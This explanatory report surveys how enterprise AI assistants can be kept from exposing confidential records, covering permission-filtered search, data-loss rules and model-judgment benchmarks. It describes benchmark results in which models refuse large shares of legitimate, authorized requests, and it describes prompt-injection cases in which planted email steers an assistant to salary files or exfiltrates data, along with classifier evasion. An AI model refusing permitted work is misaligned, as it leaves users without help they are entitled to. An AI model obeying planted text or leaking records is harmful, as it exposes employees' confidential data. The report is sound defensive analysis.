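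Dingeto and Leeney built a classifier called AgentRedGuard that checks each tool result before the agent reads it. They tested it with three models on scenarios where attacks had already worked, and AgentRedGuard cut the attacks' success rate from about 87% to about 11%. It took a median of 39 milliseconds per result on an ordinary processor, so users would hardly notice the delay. It wrongly blocked none of 110 harmless results, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to 2.7%. At that rate, a company whose agents read 100,000 results a day could lose up to 2,700 harmless ones daily.

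AgentRedGuard was trained on attacks from the same benchmark, which improved its results there. It caught 99% of attacks written by the AI models that wrote its training examples, but only 86% to 90% of attacks written by two other models. General-purpose classifiers did much worse. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 133 attacks in one comparison, probably because its developers had not trained it on this kind of text. The main test also replayed the same attacks with the classifier switched on, so it didn't measure how well the classifier works when an attacker tries to evade it.

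Classifiers are less reliable at detecting planted text that doesn't look like an instruction. In the marketplace example, a false statement about refund policy looks like ordinary evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that one system for detecting and removing injections cut the success rate of attacks that stated a new goal to 2.4%, but attacks that misrepresented current facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

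Restricting the agent's tools didn't help much with these attacks either. Their success rate fell only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent needed the refund tool for its legitimate task and the attack changed only the amount. Systems that track where each piece of data came from don't need to recognize an attack by its wording, and some have stopped nearly all the attacks in fixed tests.

EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, and AppOmni's test attack succeeded despite ServiceNow's protection. Classifiers are still worth having because they are inexpensive and block many attacks, but an administrator shouldn't connect a payroll system assuming that a classifier will catch everything.

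### Evidence of criminal use

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. This is evidence of preparation but not of successful theft, and the published attacks still have no publicly known victims.

Benchmarks can't fill this gap, because the testers decide how many attacks to make. If 7.6% of attacks on a model succeed, it will leak nothing if nobody attacks it, but may leak a lot if a criminal group sends messages automatically.

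### Few tests follow text from one system to another

Most published success rates combine cross-domain attacks with attacks that stay within a single system, such as a planted ticket that changes the reply to that ticket.

AgentRedBench comes closest to measuring cross-domain attacks separately, but its paper is inconsistent. In one appendix, Dingeto and Leeney describe 49 scenarios that involve several connectors and leave experiments on them to a later version. Elsewhere, they report running 50 such scenarios against Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 34 succeeded (68%). In each of those, the agent read planted text in one system and then changed something in another.

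That is useful preliminary evidence that such crossings are feasible, but it comes from one small model and the margin is wide, from 54% to 80%. The scenarios also count changes that involve no confidential records. For example, an email could make an agent post a false message in a chat channel without opening a restricted file.

The platform built by Chen and colleagues includes at least one complete example of an attack, in which a planted email leads an agent to retrieve confidential data from Salesforce and send it out. Their main results are grouped by field of work and type of injection, so they don't include a success rate for this kind of attack.

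None of these benchmarks measures how often a supplier's email leads a finance director's assistant to open a salary file. That would require a simulated company with separate HR, finance and legal records, employees with different rights to them, and outsiders who can write to only some of the sources. CI-Work, another benchmark of workplace agents, tests whether confidential information reaches the wrong people, but its tests don't include an attacker.

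## Checking permissions before documents reach the model

Even the most resistant models in these tests sometimes followed planted instructions, so a company can't rely on the model to protect its records. Permission trimming doesn't depend on the model, because if the search software keeps the salary file out of the context, no instruction can make the model repeat the file's contents. But the software needs correct information about who is asking and who may read each file, and products get this information in different ways.

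### From the access list to the search result

Azure AI Search is Microsoft's search service for companies that build their own assistants. Its documentation describes each step of the permission check, much of which is still a preview. Suppose Ben's company uses it to search SharePoint, and Eli, one of the two lawyers, asks a question about pay:

1. Before anyone asks anything, a program called an indexer copies the legal memo and the salary file. It works out who may read each one by combining the permissions on the site, the folder and the file.
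2. The indexer splits each file into passages and attaches the file's access control list to every passage. Microsoft notes that a passage without a list would not reach the people entitled to it.
3. When Eli asks his question, the assistant sends it to the search service with an access token, a piece of data that identifies him.
4. The service looks up the groups Eli belongs to and adds a filter to the search.
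5. The service returns a passage only if its list includes Eli or one of his groups, so he may get part of the memo but nothing from the salary file.

If the service can't look up Eli's groups, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered result. If the assistant doesn't send his token, the service returns only documents that are open to everyone. But according to Microsoft, two preview versions from 2025 returned every document to an application that had the right key, even without a user token. A careless developer could have shown the whole index to every employee. Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

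Some systems rely on the application to identify the user. In an older Azure AI Search method, which Microsoft describes as a "string comparison", the application supplies the user's identity as plain text. Amazon Web Services has developers pass the user's email address to its Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base. If a programming error attached Ben's address to everyone's questions, everyone would get results based on Ben's permissions.

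Search software also ranks passages by how well they match the question, and it can apply the filter before or after ranking. Suppose the assistant uses the ten best passages, and eight come from files Eli may not read. Filtering after ranking leaves him with two, even if the eleventh and twelfth are useful and open to him. It is also less secure. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), an account of a customer project, warns against filtering after retrieval because the restricted text has already reached the application.

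### When copied permissions are out of date

Suppose the company takes Eli off the memo's access list. He can no longer open the memo in SharePoint, but the index still has a copy of the old list. Until the indexer updates that copy, the assistant can keep quoting the memo to him.

In the customer project, the indexer ran on a schedule, and the customer accepted the limited delay this caused. The engineers suggest updating sensitive material more often, or having SharePoint trigger an update whenever someone changes a permission.

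The delay depends on the product. For the synced connectors that supply Copilot, Microsoft warned that permission changes could take up to 24 hours, because the software updated permissions only when it reread the whole source. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) announced more frequent updates, which Microsoft marked as launched in October 2026. The delay should now be shorter, though Microsoft gives no new figure.

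In Azure AI Search, the delay can last indefinitely. The indexer detects changes to the memo's own permissions, but not changes to permissions the memo inherits from its folder. Microsoft tells administrators to start a separate update after changing a folder's permissions and warns that otherwise "the index serves stale ACL data for previously ingested files", where ACL means access control list. Many companies probably make changes at the folder level, because this is less work than managing permissions file by file.

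Groups can add another delay. If the memo's list names the legal department instead of Eli, Azure AI Search looks up the department's members when someone asks a question, so removing Eli from the group should take effect without a new indexing run. AWS uses group memberships it collected earlier, so Eli could keep his access until it collects them again. According to a 2025 version of Google's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, the product's incremental updates skipped both permission data and deletions, so a document deleted at the source could remain searchable until the next full update.

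A copied list can also be wrong from the start. An administrator who sets up a synced connector for Copilot can make all its items visible to everyone, and Copilot then ignores the permissions in the source system. That setting works for a staff handbook, but on a personnel database it would let the whole company see every indexed record.

Other gaps inconvenience users without exposing any files. The Azure indexer doesn't support access for outside guests or through links that work for everyone in the organization, so some people won't find files they are allowed to read.

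### Asking the source directly

An assistant can avoid copied lists by searching the source with the user's identity when the user asks a question. Microsoft's *Create a remote SharePoint knowledge source* describes a method in which the assistant passes Eli's token to the Copilot Retrieval API, a Microsoft service that searches SharePoint on his behalf and returns only passages he may read. The search still uses an index, but according to Microsoft, it is the one Copilot already uses, so the company doesn't have to build and secure a second index.

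The service accepts 200 requests per user per hour and returns at most 25 results for each. It can't read charts or images, and it searches spreadsheets by matching words rather than meaning. These limits would hinder a finance department. *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's forum, describes a similar choice between live searches and a copied index for Google's product. Live searches are always current, but they are slower and keep each source's results separate. A copied index is faster and can combine sources, but it is only as current as its last update.

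Developers can also restrict a live search to certain places, such as the legal department's approved library. If the restriction contains a syntax error, Microsoft's service ignores the restriction and searches everything the user has permission to read, without giving an error message. The user still can't get forbidden files, but the assistant could search salary records that the restriction was meant to exclude.

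Microsoft recommends the service using the example of a consulting firm whose two largest clients are competitors. The firm must never let one client's documents reach the other. Checking each consultant's permissions prevents that if different people serve the two clients. But a partner who oversees both accounts can read both sets of documents, so the partner's assistant can put them in the same context, just as Ben's assistant can with pay and legal advice.

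### Delegated access compared with a service account

Live search usually relies on delegated access, since it needs the user's own permissions. The alternative, a service account, can admit many more requests.

| Situation | Delegated access | Service account that can read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for salaries | Admitted | Admitted |
| Dev asks for salaries | Refused | Admitted, unless other software filters the results for Dev |
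| A program compiles a report overnight with no user signed in | Refused | Admitted |
| A supplier's email steers Ben's assistant to the salaries | Admitted | Admitted |
| Name in the source system's log | The employee's | The account's |

A service account is convenient because an administrator sets it up once and employees don't have to sign in to every source. It is also hard to avoid when a company copies documents into an index, because the indexer must read the files before anyone asks about them. The Azure indexer for SharePoint can't copy access lists when it uses delegated access.

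Many assistants use a service account with wide rights to fill the index, then use the user's identity to determine which documents to return. Azure AI Search, for example, returns a document only if the application has the right role and the user has permission to read it.

An attacker who took over the account that fills the index could read more than almost any employee can. In the customer project, Microsoft's engineers gave this account access only to sites that an administrator had approved one by one. They warn against the common shortcut of granting it permission to access every SharePoint site in the company.

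When the software doesn't filter by user, every user gets the service account's access. The Google customer with the BigQuery table reported this problem. A reply in *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions* explains that Gemini Enterprise does not automatically apply BigQuery's limits on rows and columns. It suggests connecting the assistant to a separate view of the table that includes the column of permitted users. According to Google's *Configure identity provider*, administrators must turn on access control when they create a data store and cannot turn it on for an existing one.

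Service accounts also make audits harder. If one account makes every request, the payroll system's log shows thousands of reads under the same name, and investigators have to match them with the assistant's own records. C1, which sells software for managing access, advertises that it attributes each action to an employee and "not to a shared service account".

Delegated access records actions under the user's name, which may mislead investigators. In Ben's case, the log would show that Ben opened the salary file, although a supplier's message caused the search. According to Microsoft's guide to security for AI products, its audit log records prompts and responses and can list the files that Copilot opened. An investigator could therefore see that Ben asked for a summary of supplier mail and question why Copilot needed the salary file.

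### Checking everyone who will see the answer

Delegated access checks only one person's permissions, even though several people may see the answer. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue that the software should check the permissions of everyone involved before giving the model a document.

Let P be the set of people taking part in a conversation, and R(d) the set of people who may read document d. The assistant may use d only if everyone in P is also in R(d), written P ⊆ R(d).

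Suppose Ben and Dev share a chat with an assistant, and Ben asks what a legal dispute might cost the company. The search finds both the salary file and the legal memo.

| Document | People who may read it | Checking Ben alone | Checking Ben and Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | Ana, Ben, Chen | Admitted | Excluded, because Dev may not read it |
| Legal memo | Ben, Chen, Dev, Eli | Admitted | Admitted |

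If the software checks only Ben's permissions, Dev may see colleagues' pay in the answer. If it checks Dev's too, the assistant works from the memo alone. If Ana joined the chat and the software also checked her permissions, the assistant could use neither file.

The same rule covers email and shared documents. When an assistant drafts an email, it may use only material that every recipient, including anyone copied in, is allowed to read. When it helps with a shared document, it may use only material that everyone who can open the document is allowed to read.

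This would stop the attack in which Bob's email gets Alice's assistant to put confidential revenue figures in a reply to him. Bob isn't allowed to read those figures, so the software would keep them out of the draft whatever his message said. It wouldn't have to decide whether the message was malicious. Bhatt and colleagues consider this the main advantage over classifiers and output filters, which catch an attack only some of the time.

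The software must exclude the figures if the assistant sends mail by itself. If Alice reviews each draft, the software may ask for her consent instead. Asking her before the figures reach the model is safer than relying on her to check the finished draft, because she could miss what it reveals.

Under this rule, users would often have to approve sharing documents with outsiders, who appear on hardly any internal access lists. The finance manager's assistant would have to ask her before quoting the contract in a reply to the supplier, even though the supplier signed it. If she got such requests for almost every outside email, she would probably start approving them without reading them.

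The rule also works only if the software correctly identifies everyone who will see the answer. When Ben asks for a private summary of his supplier mail, he is the only participant, so the check admits the salary file. If the planted text then makes the assistant send data out in a web address, as in EchoLeak, the data reaches someone whose permissions the software did not check.

Counting the supplier as a participant would block the salary search, but it would also block legitimate comparisons between the supplier's mail and internal records. The paper defines an active participant as "any user involved in the interaction with the system", which leaves unclear whether the author of an old email counts.

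If Dev joins the chat after the assistant has quoted salaries to Ben, checking Dev's permissions at the next search is too late, because the salaries are already in the chat. The software would have to keep track of who may read each document throughout the task.

### Models trained on restricted documents

Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own documents. The search software can withhold a file from Dev, but it can't remove what the model has learned from that file when Dev asks a question. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a model trained on HR files about pay policy. An employee outside HR might learn the policy from an answer to an ordinary question, even if the model never repeats a sentence from the files.

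They therefore propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. They find the alternatives too weak:

- **Removing personal details** from the training data still leaves confidential policies and plans.
- **Scanning answers for sensitive patterns** can't show whether an answer came from a document that the user may not read.
- **Differential privacy**, a mathematical limit on how much a single record can affect a model, gives little protection to a secret that appears in many related records. Extending it to large groups of records would make the model much less useful.

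Requiring access to every document means that more training data usually leaves fewer permitted users. Suppose Ben's company also has a handbook that all five people may read. It could train a model on any of these combinations:

| Training documents | Permitted users | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dev, Eli | 5 |
| Handbook and salary file | Ana, Ben, Chen | 6 |
| Handbook and memo | Ben, Chen, Dev, Eli | 8 |
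| All three | Ben, Chen | 6 |

Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a graph problem. They draw a line between each person and each document that person may read. A model is safe if lines connect every one of its users to every one of its training documents, an arrangement called a biclique. One option is to pick the biclique with the most lines, which here connects four users to the handbook and the memo.

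Finding the largest biclique is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large graph. The suggested shortcut starts with the access lists the company already has. For each list, the software collects every document that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. In this example, the shortcut also finds the handbook and the memo. Microsoft offers customers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning.

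Counting lines treats every document as equally useful, so the winning model would be no help to Ana, who runs payroll. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important people or documents in future versions. Their rule is also harsh when permissions change, because Dev must lose the whole model after losing access to just one training document.

When several people share a chat, the assistant has to use a model that all of them are allowed to use. If one of them is from outside the company, there may be no such model, in which case the assistant must fall back on a general-purpose one.

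### Sensitivity labels and data-loss rules

A company may want to let Ben open the salary file but stop Copilot from using it. To do this, it can combine a sensitivity label, which is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or email, with a data-loss prevention (DLP) rule, which sets what software may do with files and emails that carry the label.

Labeling a file "Highly Confidential" doesn't by itself keep its contents out of Copilot's answers. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that there may be no Copilot rule that refers to the label. A company can write such a rule, or it can use a label that encrypts the file and grants separate rights to view it and to extract its contents. Under such a label, an employee with only the right to view the file can read it, but Copilot can't return its data to them.

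If this kind of check keeps the salary file out of Copilot, an instruction planted in a supplier's message can't make Copilot read the file with Ben's permissions. Ben can't ask Copilot about salaries either, but that may be acceptable because he can still open the file and search it by hand.

Microsoft documents gaps in the rules. They cover files in SharePoint and OneDrive and emails sent since January 1, 2025, but not calendar invitations or files that a user uploads directly to the chat. Copilot may still list an excluded file in its citations, and a title such as "March layoffs" could reveal confidential information. Changes to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

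Labels also don't protect all data from other systems. Microsoft says Copilot Chat doesn't recognize labels or encryption on data that a company adds from outside sources through connectors. Rules based on labels don't cover a payroll export that nobody has labelled.

A rule for one assistant may have no effect on another. According to Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, the company gave the same SharePoint files to Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise in May 2026. None of them could read a file that the user had no right to open. But when a DLP rule blocked Copilot from a labelled, unencrypted file, the other three could still read it.

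The result is not surprising, because Microsoft was advertising Copilot and had designed the rule for it. It is still useful to a company that assumes its Microsoft rules cover every assistant. Microsoft also criticizes rival products in the document for using out-of-date permissions when they copy files, but its own synced connectors have the same problem.

Since July 1, 2026, a file that Microsoft Copilot generates receives the highest label found in the data Copilot used (Kusenberg, 2026, *Copilot Created the Document*). If Ben has Copilot write a report from a confidential file, the report gets the same label, and other rules can then restrict it. Copilot can still read the original file unless a separate rule prevents it.

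One new rule depends on where the text came from. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting, off by default, that keeps external or untrusted email out of the material Copilot uses for its answers. The setting would keep the supplier's planted instruction away from Ben's assistant, but it would also stop the finance manager's assistant from reading the price in her supplier's email. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports that this setting and another new rule took a long time to take effect in tests.

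### When Copilot summarized confidential mail

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails labeled confidential even though companies had set DLP rules to exclude them. The failure did not involve an attack. Customers first reported the problem on January 21. In advisory CW1226324, dated February 3, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

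This was a software error, not a prompt injection. Nobody had planted any text, and the model was doing what the user asked, using material it should never have received.

Microsoft began releasing a fix by February 10 and later said it had updated enterprise customers worldwide. It told Neowin that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Users had written the affected emails themselves. So there is no indication that Dev could have used this fault to read Ben's mail, and the access lists still worked.

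Microsoft also said in the statement that its "data protection policies remained intact". That is true only in that the rules still existed, because Copilot was not applying them in two folders. The companies had set these rules to keep material out of Copilot even when the user was allowed to read it.

The fault may have weakened security more than the statement suggests. A company might have used the rule to keep planted instructions from reaching confidential mail. While the rule wasn't working, an attacker who steered an employee's Copilot could have reached confidential messages she had sent. Nobody has reported such an attack. Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers the fault affected, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*.

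A simple test could have revealed the error. After the fix arrived, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a confidential message about an invented project and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found the message but could not disclose its content. An administrator could run the same test in several folders after setting up a rule, and repeat it from time to time in case an update breaks the rule.

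### Which boundary failures these checks stop

Permission checks and data-loss rules address some of the five boundary failures much better than others.

| Boundary failure | Do the checks stop it? |
|---|---|
| An authorized reader has an unauthorized instructor | Permission checks don't. A data-loss rule can, if it keeps the file away from the assistant altogether |
| Files are overshared | Permission checks don't, because they apply the access list as it stands. Labels help only if someone has labelled the file |
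| A service account has wider rights than the asker | Yes, if the software filters every result by the asker's current permissions |
| One agent passes work to another | Only partly. The receiving agent must also use the original asker's rights |
| An answer reaches a wider audience than its sources allow | Yes, if the software knows the whole audience and checks everyone in it |

AppOmni's test shows why permission checks only partly protect work passed between agents. ServiceNow's agents already ran with the permissions of the user who made the request, and that user was an administrator allowed to read the restricted ticket.

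Repeating the permission check before every request would not protect Ben either, because the supplier's instruction changes what the assistant requests without changing who Ben is or what he is allowed to read.

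## Relying on the model to judge who may see what

A human assistant summarizing Ben's supplier mail would see no reason to open the salary file, even with permission to read it. Some researchers want AI models to use similar judgment. Software would give the model the user's identity and job, and the model would decide which records to use and when to refuse.

Letting the model decide who may see what is attractive because access lists usually cover whole files. The transcript of one meeting may contain both a schedule that a team needs and a remark about a colleague's sick leave. A permission check can only allow or block the whole transcript, whereas a model could read it and pass on just the schedule. A model might also handle a request that no administrator foresaw.

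*LLMAC* (2026) presents a model for access rules that depend on conditions such as the time or the relationship between two people. The model reached 98.5% accuracy in testing, while conventional rule-based systems often failed on such rules. But programmers can write many of these rules into ordinary software. There is a stronger case for using a model on the meeting transcript, because the right answer depends on what each sentence means and who will receive it.

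### Contextual integrity

Researchers often use contextual integrity, a theory that the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, to decide which disclosures are appropriate. It holds that sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms depend on the subject of the information, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

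For example, forwarding an employee's sick note to her teammates would break these norms because teammates are the wrong recipients. Using the note in a promotion memo would also break the norms because she provided it only to arrange leave.

### Leaks without an attacker

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models followed such norms at work. Each of the 125 cases has a sender, a recipient and a task. In one, a manager asks an assistant to message an employee named Ethan about quality problems in his code. The manager's records contain the details Ethan needs, but also mention a possible delay to his promotion and an HR case about his behavior.

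A typical case has four essential items, which the message should include, and four sensitive ones, which concern the same subject but shouldn't reach the recipient. Just over half of the sensitive items are legal, HR or financial records. An AI model wrote the items, then classified them without seeing the intended labels and rewrote any whose classification didn't match. To write the message, the assistant searches simulated mail, chats and meeting records, where harmless text may surround a sensitive item. Another model then checks which items the message disclosed.

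In these tests, the user makes an honest request and nobody plants any instructions. The user is allowed to read everything the assistant finds, so a check of the user's permissions would pass.

| Model | Messages with at least one sensitive item | Sensitive items disclosed | Essential items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 8.4% | 76.9% |
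| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

(The paper's appendix lists the last model as Grok-4.)

Models that included more of the essential items also tended to disclose more of the sensitive ones, although the correlation was moderate (0.40). DeepSeek-R1 leaked least but left out almost half of what the recipient needed. The trade-off is not fixed, however, since GPT-4o leaked in half as many cases as Qwen 2.5 while including about the same share of essential items.

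The cases cover five directions in which information moves through an organization. Averaging the nine models' results gives these rates:

| Direction | Who writes to whom | Messages with at least one sensitive item |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | Employees to their superiors | 40% |
| Lateral | Colleagues at the same level | 36% |
| Diagonal | People in different parts of the organization | 30% |
| External | Employees to outsiders | 23% |
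| Downward | Managers to their staff | 21% |

The models withheld more from outsiders than from most colleagues, which suggests that they can partly distinguish people inside a company from those outside it. They were worse at finer distinctions. For example, a model might withhold most internal material during a negotiation but reveal its own side's walk-away price.

Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones included more essential items but also leaked more, perhaps partly because small models overlook details in long documents. Having GPT-5 reason for longer reduced leaks only slightly. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, the share of messages that leaked fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of essential items included also fell, from 93% to 81%. Asking it to consider the sender, the recipient and each item before acting reduced leaks about as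 much, and it included 85% of the essential items.

Leaks increased when users stressed that a message should be thorough. They nearly doubled when users listed specific information to draw on, but that result is harder to interpret. In the published example, the manager tells the assistant to mention the possible delay to Ethan's promotion. An assistant that obeys may be showing poor judgment, but it is also doing what an authorized person asked.

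These rates don't predict how often an assistant leaks in everyday use, because every case contained material it might wrongly disclose. People also disagree about what is appropriate. Three company employees reviewed a sample of the cases, and any two agreed on only 81% to 89% of the items, so no model could match all three on every item.

### Do newer models have better judgment?

Developers have since replaced most of the models tested in CI-Work. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 newer agents on 117 tasks involving personal messages, calendars and to-do lists, again without an attacker. On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of the tasks. That figure is high partly because the researchers had searched for tasks in which other agents leaked, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating everyday risk.

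Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of tasks and included everything required in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included everything required in 96.6%. A model can therefore leak relatively little and still be useful, but a company can't assume that a capable model won't leak. Three simple measures also reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the answers more complete, a better result than extra instructions achieved in CI-Work.

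Models released this autumn still have trouble judging whether a request is authorized. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents, including Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, on authorized and unauthorized versions of a task. The best model succeeded on both versions only 59.8% of the time. The two Gemini 4 configurations did no substantive harm, but in about a third of the unauthorized cases they opened protected records too early. The two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely did this but refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

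Opening a record too early is risky even if the agent later refuses to disclose it, because an attacker could then use the record through planted text.

Excessive refusals were also common among slightly older models. In *SudoBench*, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused nearly every unauthorized request when told who was entitled to what, but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorized ones. Some models refused simply because a record was "HR data", whoever was asking, so a payroll manager would soon stop using them.

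### Giving the model written rules

A model might do better with explicit rules than with unwritten norms. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this with questions about databases. They gave each database four roles, ranging from full access to a few harmless tables, and compared three designs:

- **One prompt.** The model receives the question, the person's role and the access rules, then writes a database query or refuses.
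- **A separate checker.** One model writes the query, and another compares it with the rules.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

In one example, a user who is allowed to see employees' names and departments but not their pay asks for average salaries. With one prompt, the model wrote the forbidden query, and the checker blocked it because it used the salary column.

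The table shows each design's F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of forbidden requests refused with the share of refusals that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The first number is for Spider, a standard set of databases, and the second is for BIRD, which has more complex databases and longer rules.

| Model | One prompt | Separate checker | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.85 | Not tested |
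| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.85 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.88 / 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.66 |

The checker helped every model. Fine-tuning produced the best score on Spider, but the fine-tuned models had trained only on that dataset and did much worse on BIRD. A company that fine-tuned a model on its payroll database could see a similar drop when it added a legal database.

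Longer rules made all three designs less reliable. The checker's F1 score fell from 0.90 with short rules to 0.69 with long ones, which averaged about 22,700 characters. Klisura and colleagues report that wrongly granted requests rose from 5.5% to 33%. However, they report a recall of 97.4% with long rules, which would mean the checker refused nearly all forbidden requests. The two figures can't both be correct as described, so some of the 33% may be wrongful refusals.

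Ordinary software would have made none of these mistakes. It produced the correct answers for the test by comparing the tables and columns needed for each question with the person's permissions. A database can make the same comparison before it runs a query, however long the rules are.

### Training a model on an organization's roles

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, used examples to train models to judge what each of 20 roles in a fictional company may ask. Some models only granted or denied requests, while others also wrote the answers. The highest accuracy, 90.0% on one set of requests and 89.3% on another, came from models that only granted or denied requests.

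Those figures don't show how often the models gave the wrong person access. The two best models almost always rejected roles that didn't exist in the company, which is the easier task. But when the person had a real job that didn't permit the request, like Dev asking about salaries, they wrongly granted access 18.9% and 25.2% of the time.

The researchers also tested requests that falsely claimed authority, such as by posing as the chief executive. A model without special training handled 70% of these correctly, and training on similar claims raised this to 87%. The researchers did not test models that retrieve documents or address how to add or change a role without retraining the model, although companies change people's roles frequently.

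*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by describing each role in plain language. A model uses the descriptions to screen the user's question and, later, the answer. Because public company data was lacking, the researchers tested ARBITER on the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, in which classes such as wizards and clerics may use different spells. The classes stood in for job roles, and 603 spell descriptions stood in for company documents.

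ARBITER made the right decision on 85% of 389 questions, compared with 91% for a conventional filter that matched roles to document labels. Refusing every question would have scored 67%, because 261 were forbidden. The reported precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through about 9% of the forbidden questions, and the conventional filter about 2%. ARBITER also blocked more than a quarter of the legitimate questions.

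The comparison is probably biased in ARBITER's favor, because some of the conventional filter's errors occurred when the model answered without the documents, using what it already knew about the spells from training. It wouldn't know a company's salaries from training.

These three studies used small or old models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Current models would probably score higher, but DeputyBench suggests they would still make many mistakes.

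### Changing what happens inside the model

In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control the model's internal signals instead of relying on it to follow written rules. They measured how these signals changed when the model received different permission levels, and found that a few patterns accounted for most of the change. They then trained a small add-on that shifts the signals along such patterns while the model writes. Other software supplies the permission level to the add-on.

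The test used hospital records and four roles, including HR managers and accountants, with four permission levels for each role. The restricted details were already in the model's context, so the test measured whether the model would keep them out of its answer.

| Method | Answers that leaked, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers that leaked, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
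| PERMIT | 0.0% | 2.5% |

On Llama, PERMIT's answers were about as accurate as those of the model with rules in its prompt. When users tried to get around the restrictions, for instance by posing as an administrator, PERMIT leaked information in 1.0% of answers, compared with 14.0% for the model with rules in its prompt.

That is a large improvement, but the 0.0% may be too low, because the test counted a leak only if the answer repeated text from a restricted field and could have missed a paraphrase. The test also covered only attacks from the user, not instructions hidden in the records. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT in addition to existing access controls.

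Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, take the decision away from the model. They train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each business area's documents. When someone asks a question, software outside the model checks that person's credentials and switches on only the permitted adapters. Dev's questions would never activate the HR adapter, so no wording could extract what it had learned from HR documents.

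This is less restrictive than the rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose for fine-tuned models, because without access to HR records, Dev would lose one adapter rather than the whole model. But people like Ben need several areas at once, and answers got much worse when the researchers ran more than two adapters together. Training a new adapter for each combination worked best, but it requires more adapters, up to 2ⁿ for *n* areas. Adapters also control access only to what the model learned in training, so retrieved documents still need their own filter.

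### Why good judgment is not an access rule

Bhatt and colleagues argue that only fixed checks, which always give the same answer for the same person and document, can reliably keep data from unauthorized users. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden requests is useful as a warning system, but if it were the only barrier to a salary file, a curious employee would have a reason to keep rewording the question. An administrator can also read an access list to find out who may open a file, but can only test a model on examples, and upgrading the model may change the results.

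Planted text makes this worse, because the model bases its access decision on the same context that contains the text. A supplier's email could falsely state who has approved a disclosure. The email can't add Dev to the salary file's access list, but it might lead the model to treat Dev as entitled to the figures.

Giving the model people's roles wouldn't protect Ben, because his role entitles him to see salaries. The model would also have to determine that a summary of supplier mail doesn't require salary data, while processing a message written to make it conclude otherwise.

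### Using judgment on data that software has already filtered

Relying on the model's judgment is much easier to justify when software has already removed everything the user isn't allowed to read. The model can then help with decisions that access lists don't cover, such as leaving a remark about sick leave out of a message about the schedule. It will sometimes get this wrong, but without its judgment only the user could catch the remark.

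A company can also make the judgment easier by telling the model which checks to make. On 12 tasks in *DEPUTYBENCH* that required a check before access, giving agents a list of the checks, but not their results, raised success on both versions to at least 97.2% for all four models tested. Without the list, success ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%. The agents could usually apply a rule once they had it, but often did not work out beforehand that they needed one. However, if a company can list the checks in advance, it can often have software enforce them.

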